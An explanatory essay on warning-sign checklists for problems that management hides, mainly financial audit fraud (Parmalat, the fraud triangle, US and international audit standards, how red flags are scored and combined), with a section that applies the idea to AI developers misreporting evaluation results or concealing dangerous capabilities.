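# Warning-sign checklists for problems that management hides, from audit fraud to AI evaluations

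## What a warning-sign checklist does and why hidden problems defeat ordinary checks

A warning-sign checklist is a fixed list of observable facts that an auditor, inspector or regulator checks to decide where an organisation's management may be hiding a problem. The best-studied examples come from financial auditing, where the hidden problem is fraud in a company's accounts. The method could in principle also apply to AI developers, because they test their own models and largely decide what outsiders learn about the results.

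Between 1997 and 2003, the Italian dairy group Parmalat sold more than $1 billion of bonds to American investors while its accounts showed a large and growing pile of cash. A company with billions in the bank has little need to borrow, and by early 2001 some investors had asked about this. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *First Amended Complaint* of July 2004, Parmalat answered in writing that its chief financial officer had confirmed that most of the cash was in high-quality European investments. The chief financial officer was one of the people running the fraud. The auditors of a Cayman Islands subsidiary later accepted a letter confirming that €3.95 billion was in an account at Bank of America. The SEC alleged in *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, its notice of the original charges, that the letter was forged and the account did not exist. Parmalat filed for bankruptcy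 in December 2003, more than two and a half years after investors first asked about the cash.

A warning sign, or red flag, is an observable fact that is more common where management is hiding a problem than where it is not. Heavy borrowing alongside large cash balances is one example. Pressure to meet a profit target is present in many frauds but also at many honest companies, and a fact that is equally common in both groups does not help an auditor tell them apart. Even a good sign has innocent explanations. *AS 2401*, the fraud standard of the PCAOB, which oversees audits of US listed companies, lists harmless causes alongside its examples of suspicious conditions. Staff may have misfiled a missing contract, and a ledger that fails to reconcile may contain an accounting error.

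A real problem that a checklist flags is a hit, and one that it fails to flag is a miss. A flag where there is no problem is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of real problems that the list flags, and the base rate is the share of all assessed cases that have a problem. For example, suppose that 20 of 1,000 audited companies are hiding something, which is a base rate of 2%. Suppose also that the list flags 70% of those 20 companies and 10% of the rest.

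| | Hiding a problem (20) | Hiding nothing (980) |
|---|---|---|
| List flags the company | 14 hits | 98 false alarms |
| List does not flag it | 6 misses | 882 rightly left alone |

The list finds more than twice as many problems as it misses, but only 14 of the 112 companies it flags are hiding anything. The other seven-eighths are honest, because honest companies greatly outnumber those with something to hide.

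Published figures on red flags often fill in only the left-hand column of such a table. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) of 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their employers, reports that 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural red flag. This is a kind of hit rate, but investigators reported the red flags after they knew who was guilty. The survey has no matching count of honest employees who behaved the same way, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from it. The left-hand column is also incomplete, because the survey covers only frauds that were discovered, and by one estimate only about one in three is.

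Pre-employment background checks, which look for a different set of warning signs, can do far worse against the same kind of offender. ASIS (2026), an association of security professionals, reports from the same survey that 88% of the fraudsters had passed their background checks without a red flag and that employers hired the other 12% despite one. These figures understate what the checks achieve because they leave out applicants who were rejected after a check. Still, a clean background check evidently offers little protection against someone who has not yet been caught at anything.

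### Errors and concealed problems

Auditors distinguish fraud from error by intent. Both can put the same wrong number in the accounts, but the PCAOB classes it as fraud only if someone intended the action that produced it. This distinction greatly affects how well evidence works.

When a clerk mistakenly enters a €10,000 sale as €100,000, the customer's order, the delivery note and the bank receipt still show the right figure. The clerk has no reason to alter them, so anyone who compares the ledger with any of the three will see the mismatch. A manager who invents a €100,000 sale will also forge the order and the delivery note, and may have a friendly customer ready to confirm the debt, so the auditor ends up comparing the ledger with documents that the manager prepared to match it.

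Suppose that each of three checks, taken alone, misses a false figure 30% of the time. If the figure is an honest error, the checks miss it independently, so it gets past all three about 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If one person has shaped the evidence behind all three, the checks succeed or fail together, and the false figure gets past them about 30% of the time. A fourth check that relies on the same person adds almost nothing. This is one reason why, as the PCAOB warns auditors, procedures that work well against error may not work against fraud.

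People who commit fraud usually manipulate the evidence. Only 11% of the cases in the ACFE survey involved no concealment, and in 39% the fraudster had created false physical documents. Auditors have limited means of detecting this. According to the PCAOB, an audit rarely includes authenticating documents, and auditors are neither trained nor expected to be experts in it. Collusion makes detection harder because several employees may give the auditor the same misleading explanation, or an outside party may send a false confirmation. Forgery can also work without an outside party's help, as at Parmalat, where the forgers acted without the bank.

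Managers also have an advantage over other employees because they run the company's controls, the routines that should stop or expose a false entry, such as a rule that two people must approve each payment. Management override means that managers use their authority to bypass these controls. *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), the fraud standard of the IAASB, the international board for audit rules, lists several techniques, including recording fictitious journal entries, changing the assumptions behind an estimate, and altering reports that would draw attention to improper activity. From the outside, the controls may still appear to be working. The board therefore tells auditors that they are more likely to miss fraud by management than fraud by employees.

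The ACFE figures fit that warning. Frauds by owners and executives ran for a median of 23 months before anyone detected them, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees. They also cost more, with a median loss of $475,000 compared with $50,000. Some of the gap in detection time may arise because large, complicated schemes could take longer to unravel, whoever runs them.

Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in the survey, and external audits no more than about 3%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to auditors, because most of the cases were thefts, many too small to matter to a company's accounts as a whole. Only 6% involved false financial statements, an external auditor's main concern. Still, the comparison suggests that suppliers, customers and people who see a fraud from the inside have evidence that is missing from the paperwork.

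Standard setters are revising their rules with this problem in mind. The international standard takes effect for audits of periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. IAASA, the Irish audit regulator, has proposed adopting that standard's passages on override almost word for word in its *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 240 and Conforming Amendments and Consequential Amendments* (2026). In the United States, the American Institute of CPAs approved its own new fraud standard on 20 August 2026, according to Bramwell's *AICPA Auditing Board OKs New Standard Clarifying Auditors’ Role in Detecting Fraud* (2026).

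### Where to look, how likely, and whether it is so

An assessor can use a checklist to decide where to look, to judge how likely a problem is, or to prove that a problem exists. Much of the disappointment with checklists comes from assuming that a list that is good for one of these uses is good for all three.

Deciding where to look is the least demanding use of a checklist. In the invented example above, an inspector with time to examine 112 companies would find about two of the 20 hidden problems by picking at random, and up to 14 by following the list. For this purpose, the list only has to rank suspicious companies above unsuspicious ones more often than chance would. It does not matter whether a flag means a 12% or a 40% chance of fraud, as long as the ranking is about right.

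Judging how likely a company is to be hiding something also requires the base rate, which is how common the problem is. In the example, 2% of companies are hiding something, and a flag raises the chance to 12.5%. If 20% were hiding something, the same list with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would raise the chance to about 64%. A checklist can therefore support an estimate of probability only for someone who has measured both rates and has a fair idea of the base rate. The absence of a flag lowers the chance of a hidden problem but doesn't rule it out, since six of the 888 unflagged companies, or about 0.7%, are hiding something.

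A checklist cannot prove that something is wrong, however long it is, because a warning sign is by definition something that also occurs where nothing is wrong. The IAASB makes the same point about fraud risk factors, its term for conditions that suggest a motive, an opportunity or a justification for fraud (the "fraud triangle"). It says these factors "may not necessarily indicate the existence of fraud", although they have often been present where frauds occurred. Fraud also requires intention, which a ratio or a missing file does not reveal. The board acknowledges that even after an auditor has found a misstatement in an accounting estimate, it is difficult to tell whether it came from fraud or from error. Auditors also do not decide whether fraud has occurred in law.

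The Parmalat case followed this sequence. The company's combination of cash and debt gave investors good reason to ask questions and should have made them more suspicious of the accounts. It could not prove the accounts were false, because a multinational might hold cash abroad for tax reasons, and Parmalat gave investors a similar explanation. Bank of America, which kept its own records and had no stake in Parmalat's claims, settled the matter by stating that the reported account did not exist.

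### Two hidden problems at AI developers

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, for instance whether it can write working software or help someone attack a computer network. Developers publish many of their results in a system card, the report that accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Two problems with evaluations and their disclosure resemble accounting fraud. A misreported evaluation result is a published result that misrepresents what the developer tested, how it tested, or what it found. A concealed dangerous capability is a harmful ability of an AI system that the developer knows about, or avoids finding out about, and does not disclose.

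Both problems depend on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. They can let the model use software tools, word the task in several ways, or allow many attempts. These choices greatly affect the score. If a model solves a certain kind of task in 20% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. A system card could truthfully report either figure. A reader who does not know how many attempts the model had cannot tell whether a low score is due to a weak model or a weak test.

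Developers may want a high or a low score, depending on the test. A worrying result on a test for weapons-related knowledge can delay a release and the revenue that depends on it. It may also put the model over a threshold at which a law, or the developer's own safety policy, requires stronger safeguards. Developers may therefore be tempted to make little effort to elicit the capability, to report results selectively, or not to run the test. On tests of coding or mathematics, they have reason to want a high score because it improves their rank against rivals and attracts customers and investors. A developer may be tempted to overstate even a dangerous capability if alarm about the model also advertises its power. Incentives in accounting also vary, and the IAASB gives examples of managers who inflate earnings to obtain a bank loan and of managers who reduce them to save tax. An assessor needs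 to know whether the developer wants a high or low score before deciding what counts as suspicious.

Outsiders currently have few means of checking AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading developers, observes that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation or whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings. Developers that give assessors access to non-public information can still influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The proposal grades audits by assurance level, a stated degree of confidence in the conclusion that depends on the auditor's access. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest of the four levels. The best current practice corresponds to the lowest level, and Brundage and colleagues judge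 the top two not yet feasible.

Hidden problems are even harder to find in a model that nobody outside the company has used. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, points out in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that developers can build a model in secret, use it internally and announce it only on release. Meanwhile the public bears risks such as theft or misuse of the model without knowing that it exists. METR calls on developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and to adopt policies for disclosing them. It also accepts that openness sometimes conflicts with security, much as a researcher who finds a software flaw may be right to wait before announcing it. Silence about a capability is therefore a warning sign that can have an innocent explanation, like the misfiled contract.

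Bank of America had its own records, and one reply from it exposed the Parmalat fraud. An unreleased AI model has no obvious equivalent outside source, since the developer holds the model, the test logs and the record of which tests its staff chose not to run. A checklist for AI developers would therefore have to rely more on indirect signs than one for auditing accounts, with far fewer past cases to learn them from. But there are few leading developers, so an inspector could follow up every flag, although each false alarm might delay an honest company's release or damage its reputation. Whether such lists are worth using, for accounts or for AI, depends on whether they find more hidden problems than they miss and on how many false alarms they raise.

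## Drawing signs from past cases: how auditors' fraud lists were made

Every fraud list starts from known frauds. The oldest research behind today's lists concerns embezzlers, people who steal money their employer has entrusted to them. According to Skousen (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Relevance and Predictive Ability*, Donald Cressey interviewed about 200 of them in prison and set out his conclusions in *Other People's Money* (1953). Cressey concluded that the embezzlers all had an opportunity to steal, a financial problem they felt unable to share with anyone, and a way to justify the theft to themselves. A cashier might have sole charge of the till, gambling debts he hides from his family, and a belief that he is only borrowing the money. Auditors now call these three elements opportunity, pressure and rationalization, and together they form the fraud triangle.

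Interviews with prisoners could show what embezzlers had in common, but not how many honest cashiers also had debts, sole charge of a till and a readiness to excuse their own wrongdoing. Cressey's subjects had also taken money from their companies, whereas the executives who worry auditors most inflate their company's profits and may be trying to save it. An outsider can usually observe only the opportunity, because the other two elements are largely in someone's head.

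### A checklist drawn from 72 frauds

Audit firms began writing their own lists in the 1970s. *Measurement and Combination of Red Flags*, a paper on how to score warning signs, mentions lists by Touche Ross in 1974, Coopers & Lybrand in 1977 and Price Waterhouse in 1985. A team at Brigham Young University made a more ambitious attempt with a grant from another audit firm, Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co. *Auditing Implications Derived from a Review of Cases and Articles* (Albrecht and Romney, 1980) describes the team's method.

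The researchers reviewed more than 1,500 books, articles and papers, interviewed perpetrators and victims of fraud, and contacted 65 organisations that dealt with it. From this material they listed every factor that seemed to accompany fraud. They then compared the list with 72 past cases, 20 from a collection on computer fraud and 52 from published accounts, and kept each factor they found in at least one case.

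Albrecht and Romney called this a very demanding test, because the people who wrote about the cases had other interests and might not have mentioned a factor that was present. In another respect the test was very easy to pass, because a factor had to appear in only one of the 72 frauds and could be just as common at companies without fraud.

The published list has 78 signs. Thirty-eight describe pressures on a company or its managers, such as high debt or an urgent need for good earnings. Another 32 describe opportunities, such as a very complex business structure, and the remaining eight describe personal character, such as a criminal background. These three groups are close to Cressey's triangle, with dishonesty in place of rationalization. To illustrate the list, Albrecht and Romney noted which signs were mentioned in public accounts of 27 major cases. Extremely rapid expansion appears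 in 23 of the 27, and a reluctance to give auditors the data they need appears in 15. The list also includes frustration with the job and a large rise in inventory, which appear in none of the cases.

The most frequent sign, found in 24 of 27 cases, was a person in a position of trust who knew the company's operations very well, a description that fits almost any competent manager.

The project compared 49 imprisoned fraudsters with 677 people imprisoned for other property crimes and 148 college students. So few fraudsters were in prison that the team had to include managers who had embezzled as well as those who had falsified accounts. The fraudsters were older, better educated and more religious than the other prisoners, and differed only slightly from the students. The comparison showed that auditors cannot find fraudsters by looking for people who resemble other criminals. But the team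 had no matching group of honest companies, and Albrecht and Romney acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how well their red flags predicted fraud.

### Why a list needs honest companies as well

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20 of 1,000 companies are hiding something. The table below shows three signs from the 1980 list, with the rates Albrecht and Romney found in their 27 cases and an invented rate for honest companies.

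| Sign | Rate among frauds | Rate among honest companies (invented) | Chance that a company with the sign is hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted manager knows the operations very well | 89% | 89% | 2% |
| Extremely rapid expansion | 85% | 30% | 5% |
| Reluctance to give auditors data | 56% | 5% | 18% |

A knowledgeable manager is present in nearly nine frauds out of ten, but in this example such managers are about as common in honest companies, so noticing one leaves the chance that the company is hiding something at 2%. Reluctance to hand over data occurs in far fewer frauds, but it is much stronger evidence because few honest companies in the example show it.

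A sign's strength as evidence depends on the ratio of its rate among frauds to its rate among honest companies. Multiplying the initial odds of fraud by this ratio gives the odds for a company that has the sign. For the withheld data, the ratio is 56 to 5, or about 11, which turns odds of 2 to 98 into odds of about 22 to 98. A study that looks only at frauds can't provide this ratio because it doesn't measure the rate among honest companies.

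*Enhancing the auditor's fraud detection ability* (Kapardis, 1999) describes a study that Albrecht and Romney published in 1986. They prepared two questionnaires for partners at audit firms, each with 87 red flags. One version went to partners on audits where nobody had found or suspected fraud, and their answers about which flags were present served as the control.

*An Experimental Assessment of Business Students' Performance*, by Strand and Lancaster, reports that only about a third of the flags were significant predictors. This is much better than chance, since a test at the usual 5% level would pass about four of 87 flags with no predictive value. Some of the other flags may have had a little value that the survey could not detect. Still, about two-thirds of the flags, which the researchers had drawn from real frauds, showed no clear difference between audits with fraud and audits without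 it.

Later writers disagree about which flags survived. Strand and Lancaster name four: executives who are not required to take more than a day or two of vacation at a time, too much trust in key executives, inadequate internal controls, and poor accounting records. All four concern how a company is run. Moyes (2007), in *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness*, reports instead that the successful flags tended to be personal characteristics of managers. The disagreement matters to anyone building a new list because it affects whether to focus on a company's procedures or its people.

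The design may also have made the flags look more useful than they were. Partners who had been through a fraud would have known about it when they answered, and a domineering chief executive is easier to remember as a warning sign after the fraud has come out.

In 1989 Loebbecke, Eining and Willingham went back to studying frauds alone. They surveyed partners at one of the eight largest audit firms about deliberate misstatements the partners had encountered. According to *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2000), they sorted the characteristics of these cases into conditions that allowed a fraud, managers' motivation to commit it, and an attitude that let them do so. This is the fraud triangle in slightly different words. The survey drew attention to weak control over top management as an important condition. However, Beasley and colleagues point out that it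 included no companies without fraud, so it could not establish whether fraudulent companies had weaker boards than others.

Several studies in 1996 tested this by comparing companies that the SEC had accused with companies that it had not. The accused companies had a smaller share of outside directors, who do not work for the company, and their founders were more often still chief executive. Two studies found that accused companies were less likely to have an audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the accounts and the audit. But according to Skousen, a third study, by Beasley, found that having a committee made no significant difference. Beasley did find that outside directors made up a smaller share of the committees at accused companies, a difference that a checklist would miss if it covered only whether a committee existed.

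The choice of comparison companies also affects the result. Beasley and colleagues compared 66 accused companies in technology, health care and financial services with benchmarks for each industry. The accused companies had less independent boards in all three industries, and they were less likely to have an audit committee in technology and financial services, but not in health care. The comparison was rough because the benchmark survey had no category for health care, so the researchers used small manufacturing and service companies instead, and because they had board data for only 36 of the 66 companies.

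When a study matches every fraud with an honest company in the same industry, researchers also can't use it to learn whether the industry itself is a warning sign. And the "honest" companies in all these studies are companies that nobody has caught. Some may have committed fraud, which affects any attempt to measure a list's performance.

### Three US standards in fourteen years

In 1987 the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting (the Treadway Commission) published its report. In April 1988 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which then wrote the US audit standards, issued nine new ones. The AICPA (1993) explained that they addressed an "expectation gap" between the public's view of auditors' responsibilities and auditors' own view. One of them, Statement on Auditing Standards (SAS) No. 53, required auditors to design their work to give reasonable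 assurance of detecting management fraud.

According to Beasley and colleagues, much of the basis for SAS 53's risk factors came from early descriptive research. Those studies mostly described frauds without comparing them with anything. The Treadway Commission's sponsors later updated its report with a study of about 200 companies that the SEC had accused of fraud between 1987 and 1997. It also had no honest companies for comparison.

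SAS 82 replaced SAS 53 in 1997. Skousen credits it with the first authoritative definition of fraud, which was based on intent. It also required auditors to assess the risk of fraud specifically in every audit. Moyes counts 25 risk factors in the standard, which treated false accounts and the theft of assets separately. It divided the signs of theft into two groups. One covered conditions that made assets easy to steal, such as large amounts of cash or small, valuable stock. The other covered missing controls, such as a failure to screen employees or to have different people approve and record a payment.

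One of the missing controls, mandatory vacations, had appeared in the research years earlier. The 1980 list included companies where employees took no annual vacations or transfers, and the public accounts of 10 of the 27 major cases mentioned this. Strand and Lancaster name a similar flag among those that were significant in the 1986 study, and SAS 82 included a lack of mandatory vacations. Vacations can expose a theft because the person covering it up often has to be at work to do so, and a stand-in may notice what is wrong.

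In 2007, the AICPA concluded that auditors had usually reduced the factors to a checklist, which they completed without practical application and put in their working papers (cited in Hegazy and Kassem, 2010, *Fraudulent financial reporting*). An auditor could tick "no" 25 times and have a complete file without considering how this particular company might deceive him. Better signs would not have fixed this, because the problem was how auditors used the list.

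The AICPA had begun to reconsider SAS 82 before the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. *Auditors' consideration of fraud*, a review of behavioural research, lists questions that the AICPA's Fraud Task Force had raised, including whether assessing fraud risk separately was a valid idea, how auditors should identify and evaluate risk factors, and how aids such as checklists affected their judgement.

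SAS 99, issued in 2002, kept a list of warning signs but also required the audit team to discuss how and where managers could falsify the accounts, ask management what it knew about fraud, and look for information beyond the listed factors. It also grouped the signs of false accounts by the sides of the fraud triangle. The examples below come from Skousen's summary.

| Side of the triangle | Examples in SAS 99 |
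|---|---|
| Pressure | Falling customer demand; a need to raise new loans or share capital; managers' pay that depends heavily on performance |
| Opportunity | Highly complex transactions; significant bank accounts in tax havens; one person or a small group dominating management |
| Attitude or rationalization | A history of breaking securities laws; unrealistic forecasts; restrictions on the auditor's access |

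Skousen describes the warning signs in SAS 99 as examples of what an auditor may discover. Moyes counts 42 of them and writes that SAS 99 requires auditors to use them. If a researcher who studies the list can mistake examples for requirements, a busy auditor may too, and return to the form-filling that SAS 99 was supposed to end.

SAS 99 also changed Cressey's theory. Cressey argued that every fraud has all three elements, but Skousen points out that the standard suggests one is enough for a possible fraud. This is cautious, but it makes the triangle much less selective. Suppose each of the 42 signs occurs at 5% of honest companies, independently of the others. About 88% of honest companies would then have at least one sign (1 − 0.95⁴²). The real figure would probably be lower because signs cluster, as when a company that is losing customers also needs to borrow. Even so, an auditor who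 suspected every company with at least one sign would suspect many honest ones.

Kapardis reached a conclusion between these two positions. She examined 50 major frauds that police in the Australian state of Victoria had investigated, and surveyed 108 auditors about irregularities they had encountered. Both studies cast doubt on the claim, which she attributes to Loebbecke and colleagues, that all three elements must be present. Her survey suggested that two were enough for management fraud. It is difficult to establish from case descriptions that an element was absent, because the fraudster may have had a justification that nobody wrote down.

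Other critics would extend the triangle to a "fraud diamond" by adding capability, meaning whether a person is able to carry out the fraud. *The effect of alternative fraud model use on auditors' fraud risk judgments* describes an experiment with 89 auditors, in which those given an aid based on the diamond rated the risk of fraud higher than those given one based on the triangle. Higher ratings are an improvement only when there is fraud to find. The study's statistical analysis also gave some support to a revised triangle that treats rationalization as part of capability. Pressure is difficult to assess too. In *Beyond the Numbers*, Kassem finds no guidance in either SAS 99 or its international counterpart, ISA 240, on how to evaluate managers' motives.

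A checklist does not need a correct theory of why people commit fraud if its signs distinguish fraudulent companies from honest ones. Auditors already examined weak controls, and the fraud triangle is useful in practice as a reminder to also look for reasons someone might exploit them.

### Conditions for fraud and traces of fraud

The current standards contain two kinds of sign. In ISA 240 (Revised), the IAASB lists fraud risk factors, which follow the fraud triangle. It also tells auditors to stay alert for "circumstances that may be indicative of fraud" and gives examples in a separate appendix.

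Fraud risk factors are conditions that can exist before anyone has done anything wrong, such as strong competition or pay that depends on profits. Circumstances that may indicate fraud are more like traces that the fraud or its concealment may have left behind. The IAASB requires auditors to investigate when managers and employees give inconsistent answers, or when someone appears to have altered the terms of a document without telling the auditors. AS 2401, the PCAOB standard that grew out of SAS 99, includes other traces, such as a missing contract or an unreconciled ledger.

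Parmalat needed to borrow, a condition it shared with thousands of honest companies, but its pile of cash that never reduced that need was a trace of the false accounts.

An auditor can see many conditions before the company has prepared its accounts, and can plan the audit around them. But conditions are also common at honest companies. Traces should usually be rarer there, which makes each one stronger evidence, but they appear only after the fraud has begun and only to someone who checks the right records. A careful manager will also try to remove them, so finding none is less reassuring than it seems, especially at a company where the conditions for fraud are strong. A list works best if auditors use the conditions to choose where to look and the traces to decide what to look for there.

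The fraud triangle can blur this distinction. SAS 99 listed restrictions on the auditor's access under attitude or rationalization, alongside unrealistic forecasts. A manager who keeps an auditor out of a warehouse may have a poor attitude to auditors, but he may also be hiding missing stock. An auditor who treats the restriction as a sign of attitude could easily give it too little weight.

Auditors can also produce traces themselves by comparing a company's past claims with later events. The revised ISA 240 requires them to review managers' earlier accounting estimates against the actual outcomes. Suppose a manufacturer estimates its warranty repair costs each year. If honest errors are equally likely in either direction, the estimate should be too low five years in a row only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). An auditor who finds such a run has reason to ask about it, although a persistently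 optimistic manager or a single faulty component could also explain it.

This review is one part of a broader change. The IAASB (2025) said it revised the standard in response to worldwide scrutiny of auditors' role in detecting fraud. It also said the revised standard requires auditors to apply a "fraud lens" when they identify and assess risks. The audit team must discuss how managers could commit and conceal a fraud, as well as which risk factors are present. Like SAS 99, the standard depends on auditors thinking about the particular company. Whether they will do so more carefully than they did under SAS 82 is unknown, since no audit has to follow the new rules yet.

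### General and specific wording

The 1980 list includes both "a person with low moral character" and a company that uses many banks, "none of which can see the entire picture". Judging moral character is much harder for an auditor than checking a company's banks. Dishonest or unethical management is also on the list, and Albrecht and Romney found it in the accounts of 23 of their 27 cases. This is unsurprising, because the people who wrote those accounts knew that there had been a fraud. A sign worded this way nearly restates the conclusion the auditor is trying to reach.

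Specific wording makes two auditors more likely to give the same answer and shows them which records to open, but it also covers fewer frauds. Beasley and colleagues found that technology companies most often falsified their revenue, while false asset values and theft were most common in financial services. A detailed list for software companies would therefore miss much of the fraud at banks.

Specific signs also become outdated. "A highly computerized firm" was on the 1980 list and described eight of the 27 cases. It may have been a reasonable sign when few auditors understood computers, but it now describes nearly every large company.

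SAS 99 listed specific examples under general headings in an attempt to get both advantages. "Ineffective monitoring of management", for instance, includes domination by one person and poor oversight by the board. But auditors may check the examples and forget the heading. Kapardis describes a related worry among researchers that a list of red flags focuses auditors on the cues it names and may keep them from noticing others.

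### What auditors believe and what the cases show

Much of the later research on red flags consists of asking auditors which ones work. Moyes and colleagues (2006), in *Internal Auditors' Perceptions of the Effectiveness of Red Flags*, had 82 internal auditors, who work for the companies they examine, rate the 42 signs in SAS 99. The auditors rated 15 signs more effective, 14 effective and 13 ineffective. They consistently rated signs of opportunity and attitude above signs of pressure.

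Moyes then compared how internal and external auditors rated the 42 signs on a scale from one ("not effective") to six ("extremely effective"). The groups did not differ in their overall opinion, but they differed significantly on 17 of the signs. Both considered attitude and rationalization the most effective category. Other surveys that Moyes reviews had mostly similar results, although one found that auditors of large clients emphasized opportunity more. Hegazy and Kassem distributed a questionnaire to 100 external auditors in Egypt, who also thought red flags helped.

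This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Kapardis found that even experienced auditors rarely encounter material irregularities, so most have few cases on which to base an opinion. They also get little feedback, and may never learn that they missed a fraud or suspected an honest company. Because auditors have read much the same standards and attended much the same training, their agreement may partly repeat what they learned from the lists. The ratings also depend on the rater. In Moyes's survey, women consistently rated the signs as more effective than men did.

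Comparisons with actual outcomes only partly support the internal auditors' ratings. Skousen summarises a 1996 study by Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney of 92 companies against which the SEC had taken action over their accounts, each matched with a company that had faced no such action. A desire for cheap financing was a primary motive for the manipulation. This is a sign of pressure, the category the auditors rated lowest. The companies that had faced action also had weaker boards than their matches, which fits the auditors' high ratings for signs of opportunity.

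Auditors may still be right about attitude. Researchers who compare companies from the outside rely on public documents, which cover debt and directors in detail but contain almost nothing about whether the finance director lies to the auditors. These studies are therefore least able to test the signs that auditors value most. Signs of attitude may also include some of the best traces, such as restricted access, which could explain why auditors rate the category so highly.

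A fair test of these signs has to use what auditors know about their own clients, from audits with fraud and audits without. Albrecht and Romney tried this in 1986. Tseng and Chang, in *Effects Of A Decision Aid For The Assessment Of Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, ran a similar test of the SAS 82 factors, using 45 audits with fraud and 206 without. Such studies are difficult to arrange because the evidence is in confidential audit files, and an audit firm has little reason to publicise frauds at its clients, especially those it missed.

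## Combining the signs into one judgement

An auditor who has checked for 42 warning signs and found six still has to decide how worried to be. Early professional guidance discussed many red flags but, as *Measurement and Combination of Red Flags* points out, did not explain how to measure or combine them.

Auditors can combine the ticked warning signs into one judgement in four main ways. They can form an overall impression of the completed list (free judgement), count the ticks, or calculate a weighted score that gives stronger signs more points. They can also use a statistical model, which estimates the weights from past companies with and without fraud and converts the total into a probability. These methods can produce very different conclusions from the same ticks.

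### Two ticks out of ten

In a hypothetical industry, 5% of companies are committing fraud, and an auditor checks one company against a ten-item list of warning signs. Two of the signs are each present in 50% of fraudulent companies and 10% of honest ones, so each is five times as likely under fraud. The other eight are equally common in both groups and carry no information. The auditor finds only the two informative signs.

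The initial odds of fraud are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. If the two signs are independent, each multiplies the odds by five. The odds become 25 to 19, or a chance of about 57%. The other eight items don't change the odds, whether or not they are ticked, but including them in the count gives 2 of 10, which makes the company look fairly clean.

| Items ticked | Count | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Both informative signs | 2 of 10 | 57% |
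| One informative sign and one uninformative item | 2 of 10 | 13% |
| Two uninformative items | 2 of 10 | 2% |

Counting ticks can even rank companies in the wrong order. If each uninformative item is present at 30% of companies, the average honest company has 2.6 ticks and the average fraudulent one has 3.4. The company with only the two informative signs would have 2 ticks, fewer than the average honest company, although it is more likely than not to be a fraud.

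A weighted score avoids this. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition, so a tick for an informative sign adds 1.6 points and a tick for an uninformative one adds nothing. The starting odds of 1 to 19 correspond to −2.9 points. Two informative ticks raise the score to about 0.3, or a probability of 57%. Logistic regression, the usual statistical model for this purpose, works the same way but estimates the points from past cases.

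The 57% figure assumes that the two signs are independent. Signs such as "high debt" and "urgent need for a loan" would often occur together for the same reason. If the two signs always appeared together, the second would add no information and the chance of fraud would be only 21%. Simple scores count overlapping signs twice, but a statistical model can correct for the overlap if it has enough past cases.

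Ticks also discard information because most signs are matters of degree. A company that grew by 30% last year and one that grew by 300% may both get a tick for rapid growth. *Measurement and Combination of Red Flags* proposes using fuzzy sets, which are mathematical sets that something can partly belong to, so the first company might have the sign to a degree of 0.3 and the second to a degree of 1.

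North Carolina State University's *Study IDs Best ‘Red Flags’ Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud* reports that the benchmarks auditors use most often to identify fraud risk are less effective than some they use less often. How often auditors use a sign is therefore not a reliable guide to how much weight to give it.

### Auditors with and without a checklist

Most auditors who use a checklist combine the signs using their own judgement. In 1989, Pincus tested whether a red-flags questionnaire improved that judgement by comparing auditors who used it with auditors who did not, on both a fraud case and an honest one. Wood reports in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* that the questionnaire made no significant difference on the honest case, but that on the fraud case, auditors who used it rated the risk of fraud lower than those who did not.

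Later accounts differ on what went wrong. Hayes (2006), in *An examination of the factors that influence an auditor's decision*, emphasises that the questionnaire made auditors more consistent and thorough in gathering red flags. In Wood's account, Pincus speculated that its users may have considered fewer relevant facts, which is hard to reconcile with greater thoroughness. Pincus also suggested that auditors without the questionnaire focused on the bad signs, while its users considered a more balanced mixture of good, neutral and bad ones, which fits both findings. Tseng and Chang's compatible explanation is that the questionnaire did not help auditors weight the signs and add them up. An auditor could therefore collect better evidence and still reach a worse conclusion.

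*The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools* (2004) found a similar effect with a real fraud. Asare and Wright gave 69 auditors a case from an SEC enforcement action and asked them to assess the risk and design an audit programme, the list of tests they would carry out. Auditors with a standard checklist, arranged by the risk categories of the US fraud standard then in force, rated the risk lower than auditors without one.

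Asare and Wright used only a fraud case, so their result doesn't show whether the checklist made it harder for auditors to tell fraud from honesty or lowered their ratings of every company by about the same amount. An audit firm could easily fix the second problem by investigating at a lower rating. Pincus's experiment points towards the first, more serious problem, because ratings fell on the fraud case but not significantly on the honest one. This isn't conclusive, since the experiment could have missed a real fall on the honest case.

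Asare and Wright also gave some auditors a standard audit programme. These auditors designed less effective tests for the fraud than those without one, judged against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated, and were no more willing to consult fraud specialists. A higher risk rating did not lead auditors to plan better tests, but it made them more inclined to consult a specialist. A checklist that lowers the rating may therefore harm audits by making auditors less likely to ask for help.

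### How irrelevant facts dilute informative ones

Wood tested one explanation for these results, called dilution, in which irrelevant facts weaken the effect of relevant ones. For example, an auditor learns that a company's managers earn large bonuses for meeting aggressive sales goals, and then that the company has dropped one of its 11 annual holidays. The holiday should make no difference, but the auditor becomes less suspicious.

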